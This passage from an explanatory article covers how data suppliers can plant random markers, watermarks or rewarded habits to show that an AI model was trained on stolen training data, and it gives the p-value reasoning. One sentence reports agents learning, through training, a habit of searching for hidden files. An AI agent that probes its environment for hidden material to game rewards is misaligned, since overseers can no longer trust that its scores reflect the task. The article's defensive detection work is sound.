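- **Text from just before and just after the cut-off.** One study used research papers from the month before and the month after the cut-off of a model called OpenLLaMA. The two groups are very similar, but the developer may have collected its papers much earlier. The test could then be looking for papers that the model never saw.
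- **Unpublished drafts.** In some work on dataset inference, which asks whether a model trained on a whole collection, the owner compares the published version with drafts kept private. Finished work differs from drafts, however, and publication also changes what other people write.

Zhang and colleagues illustrate the last problem with Harry Potter. Suppose J. K. Rowling had chosen her hero's name at random, and "Leo Osborne" had been equally likely. A model trained on Wikipedia but not on the novels would still assign a higher probability to "Harry Potter" than to "Leo Osborne", because many Wikipedia pages mention Harry Potter.

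A private rubric has less influence of this kind because few people can quote it. But suppliers sell near-copies of their products, so a model may have learned the same wording from a rubric that its developer bought lawfully.

### A marker drawn at random

The owner can limit the risk of a false accusation by choosing the marker at random before anyone trains on the data. For example, a supplier could make a list of 1,000 random nine-digit numbers, draw one at random and print it as the project number on its simulated company's documents.

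When a suspect model appears, the supplier takes a sentence from the documents and measures the model's loss on it 1,000 times, each time with a different number from the list. It then sorts the numbers from the lowest loss to the highest. If the planted number comes in position *k* out of *N*, the p-value is

*p* = *k* / *N*.

The p-value is the highest probability that a model never trained on the documents would rank the planted number at least that high. Zhang and colleagues prove this by showing that such a model's ordering of the 1,000 numbers can't depend on which one the supplier drew. The draw was equally likely to land on any position, so the planted number comes first with probability 1 in 1,000 and among the first *k* with probability *k* in 1,000. The supplier doesn't need to know anything about the rest of the training data.

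| Position of the planted number | p-value | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | 0.001 | Strong |
| 10th | 0.01 | Fairly strong |
| 50th | 0.05 | Weak: one innocent model in 20 would do as well |
| 480th | 0.48 | None |

With 1,000 candidates, the p-value can't go below 0.001, however well the model has memorised the number. That may be too high for a supplier that tests many models. If it tests 200 models that weren't trained on its data, the chance that at least one ranks the planted number first is about 18 per cent (1 − 0.999²⁰⁰). With a million candidates, the chance is about 0.02 per cent.

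A supplier can also combine several weak results. If it plants ten numbers, each drawn from its own list of 1,000, a model that was not trained on the data has a 10 per cent chance of ranking any given one in the top 100 of its list. The chance that it does so for five or more of the ten is only about 0.16 per cent.

The calculation holds only if the number carries no useful information, so that nobody repeats it elsewhere, and the supplier can prove that it drew the number in advance. The supplier could leave the sealed list and the chosen number with a third party before the first sale. Without such proof, the accused developer could say that the supplier picked the top-ranked number after seeing the model's ranking.

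The supplier can put a different number in each customer's copy and in its own master copy. This helps in cases like Mercor's, where a Chinese developer accused of using a stolen task could say that it had bought the task. A model trained on the copy its developer bought should rank that copy's number first. If it ranks the number from another copy first, that is evidence that the developer trained on a copy it did not buy.

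Even with a low false positive rate, the test can miss a theft, because a model that trains on a number only a few times may retain too little of it to move it up the ranking. Repeating the number in hundreds of documents would help, but it would also make the marker easier for a thief to find. Other researchers had proposed similar markers, called "copyright traps", without ranking the candidates. Zhang and colleagues point out that the copyright trap test therefore had no proven limit on false accusations.

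### When the model returns only text

Anyone can measure the losses of a model whose weights are public, such as Alibaba's open Qwen models. If a developer runs its model only on its own servers and returns text without probabilities, the supplier has to rank the candidates in some other way.

The supplier can ask the model to complete the sentence 10,000 times and count how often each number on the list appears. If the planted number appears four times and no other appears more than once, it ranks first and the p-value is again 0.001. The supplier must count ties against itself, so if the planted number and 30 others each appear once and no number appears more often, the planted number ranks 31st. The proof still holds because it works with any score that the supplier chooses before seeing the results and calculates in the same way for every candidate.

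If a model writes the planted number even once, the evidence is stronger than the ranking suggests. A random guess at a nine-digit number has a one-in-a-billion chance of being right, so 10,000 guesses have about one chance in 100,000 of producing it. Zhang and colleagues accept long passages as evidence for the same reason. They cite rules of thumb that the passage should be hard to guess and at least about 50 tokens long, and that the prompt should be short or random-looking so that the model can't have copied the passage from it.

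Some older tests also work without probabilities. The survey *Privacy in Deep Learning* (2020) describes one that can detect from very few queries whether a particular user's texts were in a model's training data. But Zhang and colleagues' objection to unplanned membership tests applies to it too.

A chatbot with web access may also have looked the answer up. *Identifying AI Web Scrapers Using Canary Tokens* (2026) addresses this problem while tracing which scrapers' copies of web pages reach chatbots. The researchers put up websites containing canaries, waited two months and then asked each chatbot one question worded to prompt a live search and another worded to draw on data it already had. A supplier would need a similar check if its marker might have reached the open web.

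A simpler method works for stolen answer keys. A test maker could add eight multiple-choice questions with four options each, record one of the three wrong options, drawn at random, as the correct answer to each, and exclude these questions from models' real scores. A model that hasn't seen the key would match each recorded answer at most one time in three, so its chance of matching all eight is at most 1 in 6,561 (3⁸). A model trained on the stolen key might well match them all, and the test maker needs only the model's answers to check.

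### Watermarks in text

A watermark spreads the marker through a whole text. The program that writes the text uses a secret random seed to divide its vocabulary into a "green" list and a "red" list, and it slightly favors green tokens. A reader notices nothing, but anyone with the seed can count the green tokens. Zhang and colleagues give an example of a text that contains 28 green tokens where a person would have used about 9. The probability of this by chance is 7 × 10⁻¹⁴.

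A model trained on watermarked text uses green tokens slightly more often in its own writing. Zhang and colleagues cite research that detected this preference with high confidence when only 5 per cent of the training text was watermarked. The test needs only text from the model, and a longer sample makes a small preference easier to detect. Suppose half the vocabulary is green and a suspect model writes 10,000 tokens. A model not trained on watermarked text would use about 5,000 green tokens, with a standard deviation of 50. If the suspect model uses 5,300, it is six standard deviations above the average, which would happen by chance about once in a billion tests if the tokens were independent.

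Watermarks of this kind suit text that a model has written, such as synthetic problem descriptions or worked examples. A model would have to rewrite a lawyer's rubric to watermark it, which could change the rubric's meaning. A small theft may also fall far below the 5 per cent in that research. For example, 2,000 stolen tasks would be about 0.2 per cent of a collection the size of Reflection's, which had nearly a million tasks.

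### Why environments leave fainter traces

All these tests work best when a model has learned to predict the stolen text. Reinforcement learning raises the probability of the model's own words and actions, not of the instructions and documents it reads, and the model never sees the rubric. A project number that appears only in the instructions may therefore leave hardly any trace, even after thousands of rollouts.

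The supplier could require the model to write the marker, such as a project number on the title slide of every deck. Successful rollouts would then contain the number, and training on them would make the model more likely to write it. But the model can copy the number from the instructions each time, so it would mostly learn to copy the number rather than memorize it.

Two kinds of theft are easier to detect. If the thief also takes the records of successful rollouts and uses them for supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to predict that text, so the ranking test and watermarks work as usual. If the thief trains the model on many tasks from one simulated company, the model may learn facts about that company. Suppose the supplier keeps the expenses policy in a folder whose name it drew at random from 1,000 candidates. A model that has worked in the company hundreds of times may go straight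 to that folder without searching. The supplier could put the suspect model in a version of the company without the policy file, record which of the 1,000 folders the model opens first over many attempts, and rank the folders as before.

### Rewarding an arbitrary habit

Since reinforcement learning changes what a model does, the marker could be a habit. A slide rubric might give a small bonus for a choice that no customer would care about, such as the order of two closing slides. No published experiment appears to have tested a marker like this in a reinforcement learning environment, so its detection rate is unknown. OpenAI found that training reinforced its agents' habit of searching for hidden files, which shows that a badly built environment can leave a habit behind. But many environments could teach that habit, so it wouldn't identify a particular stolen set.

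To make the habit identifiable, the supplier could pick one of ten options at random for each of three choices: the order of the closing slides, the pattern of the file name and the label on the notes page. That gives 1,000 possible combinations. The supplier would later ask the suspect model for several hundred decks, score every combination by how often its three options appear, and see where the one it picked ranks.

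The supplier should reward each choice separately, because a model that chose all three options by chance only once in 1,000 decks would rarely earn a bonus for the whole combination. If the model picks an option one time in ten, that option will almost certainly turn up in 64 attempts.

The bonus also has to be small, because customers are paying for better slides. If the final reward is 0 or 1, a small bonus changes the result only for decks close to the pass mark, so the habit may be too faint to detect. Customers' own models would learn the habit too, and a customer who found it might reasonably complain that the supplier had sold a deliberately flawed grader.

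### Removing the markers, and what a match proves

A thief who expects markers can rewrite the text, drop details that look out of place and mix the tasks with others. Rewriting the text would probably remove planted numbers and weaken a watermark, but it wouldn't affect a habit that the grader rewards. To remove that habit, the thief would have to rewrite the rubrics, which are often the expensive part of the set. Heavy cleaning can also break tasks. The supplier therefore has a better chance of showing that a model was trained on its data if it puts several kinds of marker in different parts of the files than if it repeats one marker everywhere.

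Even a p-value of one in a million shows only that the model trained on the marked data. It doesn't show who copied the data or whether the developer knew it was stolen, which matters under the trade-secret test. To prove those things, the supplier would still need access logs, messages or a witness.

The accused developer may also dispute the result. *Can Membership Inferencing be Refuted?* (2023) examines how a model's owner could answer such a claim when both the model and its training data are private. The most direct answer would be letting a court-appointed expert search the training records for the disputed tasks. If the records are complete, the search could settle whether the model was trained on them. A strong result from a planted marker could help persuade a judge to order that search.
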